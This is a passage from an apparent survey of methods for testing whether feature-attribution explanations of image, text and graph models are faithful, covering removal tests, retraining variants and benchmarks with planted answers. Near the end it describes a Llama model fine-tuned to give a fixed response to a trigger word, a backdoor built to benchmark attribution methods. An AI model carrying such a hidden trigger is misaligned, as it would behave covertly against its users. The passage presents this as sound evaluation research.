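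The image curves fit the same pattern. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to an input with four units, and the probability falls to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 as the units are removed one by one. The deletion area is the mean of those four values, 0.3, and the average comprehensiveness over the four steps is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

| | Images | Text | Graphs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the explanation | Deletion (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Fid+ (high is good) |
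| Keep only the explanation | Insertion (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Fid− (low is good) |

"Sufficiency" is easy to misread, because a high score means that the highlighted words were not sufficient.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) points out that insertion is deletion in reverse order. Adding the top 10 of 100 patches to a blank picture produces the same image as blanking out the other 90. The two curves still favour different maps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion begins close to the real picture and favours sharp maps, while insertion begins far from it and favours maps that spread their scores more widely. The point at which removal stops also matters. Most image studies remove every pixel in turn, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions others that stop after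 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

### Why a large drop can mean little

Suppose a GNN classifies 90 of 100 graphs correctly. A researcher then removes the edges an explainer marked, keeps only those edges, or removes the same number of edges at random.

| Input | Correct answers | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full graph | 90 | |
| Explanation removed | 40 | Fid+ = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Only the explanation kept | 85 | Fid− = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
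| Random edges removed | 45 | Fid+ = 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 |

The explainer's Fid+ of 0.50 is only slightly higher than the 0.45 for random edges, a difference of five graphs. The random score may be high because the evidence is spread over many edges, so that random removal destroys much of it, or because the GNN fails on any graph with that many missing edges. Fid+ alone cannot distinguish between these. The Fid− of 0.05 is more encouraging, but it also needs to be compared with a random baseline. If the GNN also classified 85 graphs correctly from an equally small random set of edges, the low Fid− would not be evidence that the explainer had found the edges that matter.

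*ERASER* compares explanations of text models with random scores. On film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention, against 0.058 for random scores. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.105, only slightly above the 0.081 for random scores. Its sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.583, against 0.487 for random scores, so the words with the highest attention preserved the prediction less well than randomly chosen words did.

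### Inputs the model has never processed

An input unlike the training data is out-of-distribution, and a model's output for it is unreliable. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on images. Their classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour. But a new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there, and the original network could not use it.

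Blacking out a single region causes a milder version of this problem. A black square over a dog's head removes the head but also adds a dark object with sharp edges.

In text, deleting "superb" from "The plot drags but the acting is superb" leaves an unfinished sentence. Replacing it with a mask token keeps the sentence's length, but a classifier trained on ordinary reviews has not learned to judge sentences containing one. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, consider such unfamiliar inputs the main drawback of the usual faithfulness tests, and Hase, Xie and Bansal devoted a 2021 paper to the problem. Unfamiliar inputs may also explain some odd results in *ERASER*. For yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, one model's probability for its answer was on average 0.154 higher when it was given only the words LIME picked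 than when it was given the whole passage. The missing words may have contained evidence against the answer, or the model may be overconfident on fragments.

Removing part of a graph can also disconnect it. Removing one bond, for example, can split a molecule in two, so that no message can pass between the halves. Keeping only the explanation changes the graph even more. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of NO₂ in the MUTAG molecules, an explanation with just two edges, which is smaller than any molecule in the training data.

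*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) plots a GNN's internal representations of MUTAG molecules and of the explanations alone. The explanations of toxic molecules were valid toxic fragments, but they lay closer to the non-toxic molecules and the GNN classified them as non-toxic, so Fid− would wrongly penalise them.

The results also depend on how edges are removed. Hard removal deletes the edges and any nodes left without one, while soft removal keeps the whole graph and sets the edges' weights to zero. On five of six datasets, the top three explainers under hard removal differed from the top three under soft removal. On a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs, the explanation that scored best was a deliberately wrong one, which assigned high importance to the irrelevant edges and low importance to the relevant ones.

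One way around the problem is to remove nothing. Zaman and Belinkov give a multilingual model a sentence and its translation, both natural inputs, and check whether an explanation method gives matching words similar scores. Across English and four other languages, the methods' average rank correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.72, and the norm of gradient times input scored highest. But this only tests consistency. A method that measures the size of a layer's activations and ignores the output being explained scored 0.70, close to the highest.

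### When other evidence remains

Removal can also fail on inputs that the model handles well. For example, a review might contain both "superb" and "brilliant", either of which is enough on its own, as in the two-cue function from the section on gradients. The model's probability for "positive" is 0.9 with at least one of the words and 0.5 with neither.

| Highlighted | Probability after removal | Probability from the highlight alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
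| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "superb" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "superb" and "brilliant" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "plot" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

"Superb" gets the same comprehensiveness score as the irrelevant "plot" and the same sufficiency score as the complete explanation, so both scores are needed to tell the three apart. Real data often have this kind of redundancy. When Amara and colleagues removed a random half of the edges from MUTAG molecules and let the GNN adapt to the loss, it was still 85% accurate.

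### Training new models on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make damaged images familiar by training on them. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Use the original network to score every pixel in all training and test images.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times for each version.
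4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts as a better explanation.

They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which were related to the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy fell only after all 12 useless features were gone.

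On ImageNet and two other image collections, removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad was no better than random removal. Two variants were much better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

These results are hard to interpret because ROAR evaluates the new networks, not the one that produced the explanations. The classifier in the opening section recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture, and its heatmap correctly marked the tag. A new classifier trained with the tags covered could learn the shape of a horse instead and do about as well, in which case ROAR would give the faithful heatmap a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) points out more generally that ROAR measures how well a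 method finds the key features of a dataset, rather than those of a particular model.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network differs from the original. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This argument is reasonable when both networks learn from the same pictures, but it only justifies trusting good scores, where accuracy falls. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or the new network may have found a substitute for them.

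Retraining makes redundancy a bigger problem. Suppose a text classifier relies only on "superb", and most reviews with that word also contain "brilliant". Deleting "superb" would change the original classifier's predictions, but a retrained one can learn to use "brilliant" instead. Hooker and colleagues therefore test the effect of removing different amounts of the input, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last substitute is gone.

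In 2021, Madsen, Meade and colleagues developed recursive ROAR, a version for text. It masks the highest-scoring tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores with the retrained model, and repeats. In the example, the first round masks "superb", the retrained classifier relies on "brilliant" instead, and the second round masks that too. Recomputing the scores deals with redundancy, but it also moves the test further from the original model, because every round after the first uses scores from a newly retrained one.

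### Gaps that reveal the label

A retrained network can also learn from which pixels were removed. If a saliency map gives the outline of a bird high scores, ROAR paints over the outline in a flat colour, and a new network may recognise the bird by the shape of the painted area. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the positions of missing pixels give the new network an extra cue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues analysed this leakage in 2022 and, according to Zheng and colleagues' summary, found that the pattern of removed pixels can contain enough information about the class to affect the outcome. Self-explaining models use the same kind of signal when they encode an answer in the positions they select.

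Leakage may partly explain why gradient maps did worse than random pixels in ROAR, since random gaps contain no information about the class. A map's smoothness also affects its score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR on small photographs and found that Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better than its own method. Blurring its own maps largely removed the difference. Blurring adds no knowledge of the model, so an improvement from blurring alone is a reason to doubt the score. A likely explanation is that a smooth map removes whole patches, whereas a new network can fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours. Hooker and colleagues also noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects.

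Rong and colleagues proposed the ROAD test to reduce both the leakage and the computation needed for retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD are persistently biased towards blurry maps.

Hooker and colleagues also tried the opposite, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and retraining. All the methods then had similar scores, so this version was of little use for comparing them.

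### Fine-tuning a GNN on damaged graphs

GInX-Eval adapts ROAR to graphs. Amara and colleagues remove the top 10% of edges from every training and test graph, then the top 20%, and so on. At each level they train the existing GNN further instead of starting from scratch. The result therefore describes a modified copy of the original GNN, and each explainer gets different copies. The score at removal level $t$ is the copy's error rate:

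$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{test accuracy after removing the top fraction } t \text{ of edges}$$

A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big[\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big]$$

If removing the first 10% of the edges raises the error rate by 0.2, EdgeRank increases by 0.2. If raising the share removed from 80% to 90% causes the same rise in error, EdgeRank increases by only 0.04.

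Amara and colleagues validated the procedure on artificial graphs that contain either a house-shaped pattern or a grid. They removed edges following the correct ranking, its reverse, or a random ranking. Without further training, accuracy fell under all three rankings. With further training, accuracy fell sharply after the first 10% of edges were removed under the correct ranking, began to fall after 20% under the random ranking, and did not fall under the reversed one.

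On the other datasets, except for one set of molecules, removing random edges hurt the GNN about as much as removing the correct ones. Amara and colleagues attribute this to correlations between edges and to random choices including some of the correct edges. They also report that Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer did no better than random edges. This is weak evidence against those explainers on datasets where the correct edges did not clearly beat random ones either.

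The explanation's size further complicates the comparison. If an explainer scores only 10% of the edges above zero, removing 50% of the edges means choosing most of them arbitrarily. Amara and colleagues therefore compare explainers at a removal level just above the size of the correct explanation. For MUTAG, where the correct explanation covers about 4% of the edges, they remove 10%.

Information can also leak in GInX-Eval, since the GNN trains on graphs whose missing edges depend on the explainer. With soft removal, accuracy fell about a tenth as much as with hard removal. Amara and colleagues conclude that the GNN can still learn from edges with a weight of zero, so they prefer hard removal.

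### Removing only a small part

Robust Fidelity, the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, leaves the original GNN unchanged. They wanted a test for models that nobody outside the developer can retrain. Instead of removing the whole explanation, it removes each of its edges with probability $\alpha_1$. For the counterpart of Fid−, it keeps the whole explanation and keeps each of the other edges with probability $\alpha_2$:

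$$\text{Fid}^+_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(G \setminus \text{random part of } r)\big], \qquad \text{Fid}^-_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(r \cup \text{random part of the rest})\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random draws and graphs. These are the ordinary scores when $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, and every explanation scores zero when $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ because the graph stays intact. Zheng and colleagues used 50 draws with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so each draw removes about a tenth of the relevant edges. The Extension Sufficiency Test also varies the rest of the graph at random, but it uses the largest change instead of the average.

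To check the scores, they took graphs with known explanations and damaged the explanations by leaving out up to 90% of the correct edges and adding up to 90% of the wrong ones. A good score should rank the damaged explanations by their number of errors. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the number of errors for two common GNN designs, GCN and GIN. The ideal is −1 for Fid+ and 1 for Fid−.

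| GNN and data | Fid+ | Fid+, partial removal | Fid− | Fid−, partial removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GCN, trees with cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GIN, trees with grids | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The ordinary scores nearly fail on MUTAG with GCN but work well on the same molecules with GIN, so the out-of-distribution problem depends on the model as well as the data. Partial removal succeeds in seven of the eight combinations tested. In the eighth, GIN on trees with grids, every score ranks the explanations exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN, which was designed for whole graphs, generalises poorly when classifying single nodes. Alternatively, the model may not rely on the grids, in which case the supposedly correct explanation would be wrong for it.

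Partial removal often leaves small explanations intact. If the explanation is the two edges of NO₂ and each is removed with probability 0.1, both survive in 81% of draws, so only 9 or 10 of the 50 draws would test the explanation. Zheng and colleagues note that an explainer can still get the best possible scores by marking the entire graph, so only explanations of similar size are comparable.

### One copy trained on random gaps

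A year later, Zheng and colleagues combined partial removal with further training in F-Fidelity. They copy the model and train the copy on inputs with random units missing, up to a fraction $\beta$ of the input. The gaps do not depend on any explanation, so they cannot leak the label the way ROAR's gaps do. One copy serves for all explainers, which is also much cheaper than retraining for each. The test then removes a random part of the explanation, but never more units than the copy experienced in training. For an explanation with $s$ of the input's $n$ units, the fraction removed is

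$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_{\text{orig}},\; \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

In a text of 100 words with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha_{\text{orig}} = 0.5$, removing half of a 40-word explanation would delete 20 words. But $\beta$ limits removal to 10 words, so $\alpha$ drops to 0.25.

This limit also makes the test useful for estimating how large an explanation should be. Suppose 10 words in the text matter equally and the explainer ranks them first. If the explanation has 10 words, the test removes 5 of them, all important. If it has 20, the test removes 10, of which 5 are important on average. If it has 40, the limit keeps the number removed at 10, of which only 2.5 are important on average. The score therefore rises until the explanation contains all the important words, levels off, and eventually falls. Zheng and colleagues prove that the score follows this pattern under idealised assumptions,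 and use it to estimate the right size. The proof requires an explainer that already ranks the units correctly, so it does not help to identify a bad explainer.

The evaluation of F-Fidelity covered images, sensor recordings and text, and didn't need known explanations. It took the scores from an established method and replaced growing shares of them with noise, up to 100% in most of the experiments. More noise should make an explanation worse. The table shows how the tests that remove high-scoring units ranked these versions across explanation sizes from 5% to 95%. A value of −1 means the right order, and 1 means exactly the reverse.

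| Data and starting explanation | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Robust Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Boiler sensors, Integrated Gradients | −0.98 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
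| Film-review sentences, Integrated Gradients | −1.00 | not tested | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR did worst with Grad-CAM, and on CIFAR-100 it almost always ranked the noisier explanations as better. The tests that keep high-scoring units and remove the rest ordered all the image explanations in the table correctly. On the boiler sensor data, these tests were harder to get right than those that remove the high-scoring units. Their correlations, ideally 1, were 0.22 for ordinary removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for Robust Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

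For text, ordinary removal was nearly perfect on both film reviews and yes/no questions. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to text models' robustness to missing words. The out-of-distribution objection to erasing words is sound in principle, but it made no practical difference in these experiments. They recommend first measuring how fast accuracy falls when random units are missing. If it falls slowly, the ordinary test is good enough.

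The experiment assumes that the starting explanation is good. If Grad-CAM's maps for CIFAR-100 were hardly better than noise, adding noise would not make them much worse, so there would be no correct order to recover. That might explain why even F-Fidelity reached only −0.60 on that dataset.

F-Fidelity also evaluates the copy rather than the original, and training on random gaps can change what a model relies on. If the original classifier used only "superb", that word would often be missing during the extra training, and the copy could learn to use "brilliant" as well. Removing "superb" would then hardly affect the copy, although the original depended on it entirely.

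### Scoring explanations by generalisation

A proposal from February 2026 makes use of out-of-distribution inputs instead of avoiding them. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reason that if an explanation marks the true cause of a label, a GNN that concentrates on it should also work on unfamiliar graphs. They train new GNNs with a penalty on the gradients of all nodes outside the explanation, which discourages the GNN from using those nodes. They then test these GNNs on a different kind of graph, such as heavier molecules than those in the training data. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the relative gain over a GNN trained without the penalty:

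$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}}{\text{accuracy without it}} \times 100\%$$

An increase from 0.70 to 0.735, for example, gives a score of 5%.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 GNNs on two artificial and two molecular datasets. They divided each dataset into four groups by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one group and tested on the other three. With the correct explanations and one type of GNN, the score was positive in all 32 cases they list, from 0.01% to 10.58%. But each figure is the best result from the three test groups, which makes positive scores more likely even if the explanations do not help. With another type of GNN, GIN, some scores on one set of molecules were negative.

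On MUTAG, most of the eight explainers scored above zero but well below the correct explanations. On artificial graphs where the label depended on triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero, mainly because the test reduces all of an explainer's output to its most common connected pattern and marks every match in every graph. That pattern was often a path of three nodes, which matches almost everywhere. When every node was marked as important, the penalty applied to nothing, so training was the same as without an explanation.

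The score also depends on whether the marked nodes help new GNNs predict the label, which is different from whether the explainer is faithful to the original GNN. If the original GNN relied on a pattern that merely accompanies toxic groups in light molecules, a faithful explainer would mark that pattern. New GNNs that concentrated on it would do badly on heavy molecules, so the explainer would get a low score even though it described the original GNN correctly.

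## Testing an explanation against a known answer

Removal tests infer what matters to a model from its response to a damaged input. Researchers can instead compare an explanation with a reference answer fixed in advance. Some reference answers are marks made by people, which test whether the explanation is plausible. To test faithfulness, researchers add a cue that decides the label, train a model on the altered data, and check whether the explanation marks the cue. This test works only if the model relies on the cue.

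### Answers marked by people

For photographs, the reference answer is usually the outline of the object. For text, it is the words that annotators highlighted, as in the datasets of *ERASER*. In one of these, e-SNLI, annotators marked the words that show whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first. For MUTAG molecules, it is the chemical groups known to cause mutations.

A model can be right for reasons other than those an annotator would mark. Suppose a classifier must decide whether "The dog is not moving" contradicts "A dog runs along the beach". An annotator would mark "runs", "not" and "moving". *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) points out that classifiers for this task tend to rely too heavily on negation when they predict a contradiction. If the classifier relied on "not" alone, a faithful explanation would miss two of the three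 marked words, while an explanation that matched the annotator's marks would get a perfect score.

Chemical knowledge also leaves it uncertain which atoms explain a label in MUTAG. The labels come from experiments, and *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) notes that they may depend on subtler factors than the nitro group. *BAGEL* (2022) points out that it is not always clear whether a model used the answer that people collected. Even so, comparison with annotated subgraphs remains the typical way to evaluate graph explainers, according to Tortorella (2025).

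### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random positions in scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 pictures for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object classifier to guessing but did not hurt the scene classifier. Painting the scenes grey hurt the scene classifier but not the object classifier.

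These checks do not reveal exactly how important a dog is to either classifier, only that it matters more to the object classifier. Yang and Kim therefore used three comparisons:

- For the same picture, the object should score higher with the object classifier than with the scene classifier.
- With the scene classifier, the object should score lower than the scenery it covers.
- A dog-like patch, adjusted until it leaves the classifier's output almost unchanged, should change the score of its region by less than 10%.

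Among the methods that score pixels, Grad-CAM gave the largest contrast between the two classifiers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on the second comparison. On the third, most of the other methods gave the useless patch much higher scores in over 80% of pictures. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are prone to this error because they depend directly on pixel values. The plain gradient did not have this problem, but it showed little contrast between the two classifiers.

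In a finer test, Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers. The first classifier's training images showed dogs only in bamboo forests, the second's showed them in two kinds of scene, and so on up to all ten. A dog reveals less about the scene when more kinds of scene contain dogs, and removing it generally reduced accuracy by less. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's importance, while guided backpropagation kept showing the dog's outline.

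The second comparison has an imperfect reference answer. Removing the object raised the scene classifier's confidence for 86.7% of the pictures it had classified correctly, but made little difference for the rest. If a dog covers a blank wall that the classifier does not use, a faithful map need not score the wall higher than the dog.

### Words inserted into reviews

Bastings and colleagues planted cues in film reviews and in comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They took copies of existing texts, inserted special tokens that occurred nowhere in the original data, and set the label according to one of three rules:

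- **One token:** #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 determines the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, the researchers also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not be a reliable cue.

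They then ran two checks on test texts that all contained the cue. Models trained with the cue were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. The cue was therefore necessary for the high accuracy. But for the two-token rules, the checks do not prove that a model used both tokens. In the ordered-pair test, a model could get every answer right by detecting only which special token comes first. The ordinary texts with single tokens make this less likely but do not rule it out.

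The table compares two ways of turning a token's gradient into one score for short film-review sentences, taking the gradient's norm and taking its dot product with the token's embedding. Precision is the fraction of the highest-scoring tokens that were planted, using the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others.

| Model and score | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
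| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, dot product | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| BERT, norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, dot product | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The choice that works better for the LSTM works worse for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the connections that skip layers in BERT make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking the norm reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all nine combinations of dataset and rule. They attribute a concurrent study's result of only 12–13%, in a search for single planted words in the same film-review data, to this averaging.

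The baseline for Integrated Gradients mattered almost as much. On BERT, precision ranged from 0.47 to 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline and from 0.14 to 0.79 with the padding token. With an all-zero baseline, the results were identical to those of the dot product. Precision also doesn't measure how far down the list a missed token is. For ordered pairs in the toxicity data, two scores for the LSTM had similar precision (0.56 and 0.60), but on average both planted tokens were within the top 13 tokens for one score and the top 21 for the other.

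Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for finding simple token cues in BERT. Their figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.99 and 0.29 is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Houses attached to random graphs

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on random graphs with small patterns attached, such as a house made of a square and a triangular roof. The GNN predicts each node's role, and the explanation should mark the pattern the node belongs to. Tests of later explainers, including PGExplainer and SubgraphX, used the same datasets or close variants.

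Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, prefer planted answers to removal tests, but they found several flaws in how existing benchmarks used them, as Chaszczewicz recounts. One is that a GNN may predict a class by default. Suppose every graph contains either a house or a cycle, and the GNN outputs 1 (for "cycle") if it detects a cycle and −1 (for "house") otherwise. Deleting the house leaves the output at −1, so a faithful explainer need not mark the house, but the benchmark would still count the house as the right answer.

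Redundant evidence causes a similar error, because a GNN may need only part of a pattern to predict the label. A house has six edges, three of which form the triangle. If the GNN detects only triangles, a faithful explanation marks just half of the reference answer, while an unfaithful one that marks all six edges gets a perfect score.

An explainer can also do well without examining the GNN. Both neighbours of the node at the tip of the roof belong to the house, so marking the nearest nodes gets much of the answer right. Personalised PageRank ranks nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps returning to the chosen node. It uses only the graph, yet *GraphFramEx*, by Amara, Ying and colleagues, found that it performed best on artificial benchmarks. A high score on those benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that an explainer has revealed anything about a GNN.

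The last two problems concern the GNN itself. If it has learned the task badly, it may use irrelevant edges, and an explainer that marks them is correct. But even an accurate GNN can be designed in a way that lets irrelevant parts of the graph affect its output. Suppose it averages the values of a node's four neighbours, and the relevant neighbour holds 4 while the three irrelevant ones hold 0. The average is 1, and deleting the edge to an irrelevant neighbour raises it to 1.33.

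Faber and colleagues designed three new datasets to avoid these problems. GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, which models the dependencies between features and predictions, did not perform well on them. Gradient methods had mixed results, and no method did well on all three.

### The same pitfalls in images and text

Default predictions are also common outside graph models. A toxicity classifier can treat a comment as harmless unless it finds a toxic phrase, in which case a harmless comment contains no words for an explanation to mark. Similarly, a chest X-ray with no sign of disease may have no region to mark.

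The inputs in these tests can also be redundant, so a model may need only part of the evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *AttributionLab* that a network that recognises squares might use the whole square, its sides or only its corners. Similarly, a classifier might need only the two numbers in a review that ends with "3 out of 10".

Trivial explanations can also score well. Many photographs have their subject in the centre, so a round blob in the middle overlaps with many object outlines. Yang and Kim avoided this by pasting objects in random places. Inserted words are easier for a trivial method to find, because the special tokens occur nowhere in the original data. A method that always marked the most unusual words would have perfect precision on all three rules, whatever the model did. A good control would insert the same tokens without any link to the label, train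 another model, and check that the method stops favouring them.

Poor training is a problem for every kind of data. Text models that mix information from neighbouring words have a problem very similar to the averaging one, because an irrelevant word can change how strongly the model represents a relevant one.

### Networks with weights set by hand

A model can reach high accuracy without using the whole planted cue. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures but had learned to ignore the objects in the centre. Scoring explanations by whether they highlighted every relevant object would have penalised a faithful explanation for leaving out the central ones.

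They therefore built a network without training it. It has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, all set by hand, and it identifies the most common colour among the coloured patches in a picture. To detect an orange pixel with the red, green and blue values 255, 127 and 0, it computes

$$C(r,g,b) = \max\big(0,\; I_{255}(r) + I_{127}(g) + I_{0}(b) - 2\big)$$

where $I_n$ is 1 if a value equals $n$ and 0 if it is any other whole number. An exact match gives 3 − 2 = 1, while two matching values give 0. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. Every pixel in the patches is therefore relevant, and all count equally, whereas the background is irrelevant.

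A method passes if its F1 against the known answer is at least 0.5. Several methods passed or failed depending on their settings or on what the researchers counted as correct.

| Method | Fails | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | Black baseline | Baseline in the true background colour |
| Covering parts of the image | Black baseline | Baseline in the true background colour |
| LIME | Regions from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | Regions from the newer SAM algorithm |
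| DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values | Positive and negative scores judged separately | Signs ignored |

The true background was a very dark grey (20 out of 255 in each colour channel), so a barely visible error in the baseline made two methods fail. Grad-CAM passed the test for positive evidence, but only when compared with a blurred version of the answer, to allow for its coarse maps.

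The same set-up can test removal scores, because the correct ranking of methods is known. The rank correlation between insertion scores and the known answer was 0.42, but fell to 0.02 when the network responded erratically to unfamiliar colours. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022), by contrast, found a high correlation between its removal-type scores and agreement with the reference answers on three graph datasets.

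*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) also sets weights by hand, but for small networks that process tables of numbers. Each network has one specific behaviour, as a unit test in software checks one function. In one test, an input of zero carries meaning, as a heart rate of zero would. Gradient times input always scores that input zero, and its mean squared error was 11.9, compared with 0 for Integrated Gradients.

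Another test exposed a programming error in Captum, a popular software library. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backward through a network, should give little credit to inputs that don't affect the predicted class, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a rescaling step to the wrong type of output. After they corrected this, the error was 0. A removal test on a trained model might have shown a bad score, but it would have been much harder to tell whether the method, the model or the software was at fault.

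Even when every weight in a model is known, credit for its output can be divided among the inputs in more than one way. Lee and colleagues derived their reference scores by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero, and recording the effect. Shapley values divide the credit differently when either of two cues is enough on its own to produce the output, so a benchmark based on one definition will penalise methods that correctly compute the other.

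XAI-Units uses trained models for images and text. The image models learned to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, explanations of a convolutional network assigned about 94–96% of the credit to the shape. When shapes tended to appear with particular backgrounds, the figure was only 50–53%, probably because the network had learned to use the background. For a vision transformer, it was 68–71% even with balanced backgrounds. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer tends to concentrate less on one area. These percentages alone do not measure faithfulness, because an explanation that gives credit to the background may be correct if the model used it.

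For text, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. A second version gave this response more reliably but lost more of its ability on other tasks. A score of 1 is ideal.

| Method | First version | More reliable version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
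| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order for both versions, but all the scores for the first version are close to zero. Someone who tested only that version might conclude that every method had failed. Single-token removal also has an advantage here, because the fine-tuning made one word determine the response.

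### Simple patterns in real molecules

Zitnik Lab's *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* presents GraphXAI, a library that generates many types of artificial graphs with planted explanations. The generator is designed to avoid the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues described. Chaszczewicz reports that SubgraphX did best on the generated graphs. Gradient methods did best on three real-world datasets, which the researchers had modified so that each explanation was unique.

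B-XAIC combines real graphs with artificial labels. The graphs are 50,000 molecules, each with seven yes-or-no labels. Three labels record whether the molecule contains boron, phosphorus or a halogen such as chlorine. The other four record whether it contains an indole (a particular pair of fused rings), any of 480 patterns that cause false positives in laboratory screening, more than four rings, or a ring of more than six atoms. The relevant atoms are known because a fixed rule sets each label.

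The best GNN tested, a GIN, had an F1 above 98% on five of the seven tasks, with both answers weighted equally. Its F1 was 92% on the screening patterns and 70% on large rings, so the paper's description of the model as "near-perfect" does not hold for every task.

Proszewska and colleagues allow for default predictions by testing molecules with and without the pattern separately. If a molecule lacks the pattern (boron, for example), no atom should stand out, so the first score is the share of these molecules in which none does. For molecules that contain the pattern, the second score is the chance that a relevant atom ranks above an irrelevant one, which is 0.5 if atoms are scored at random. The table shows averages over the seven tasks for the GIN.

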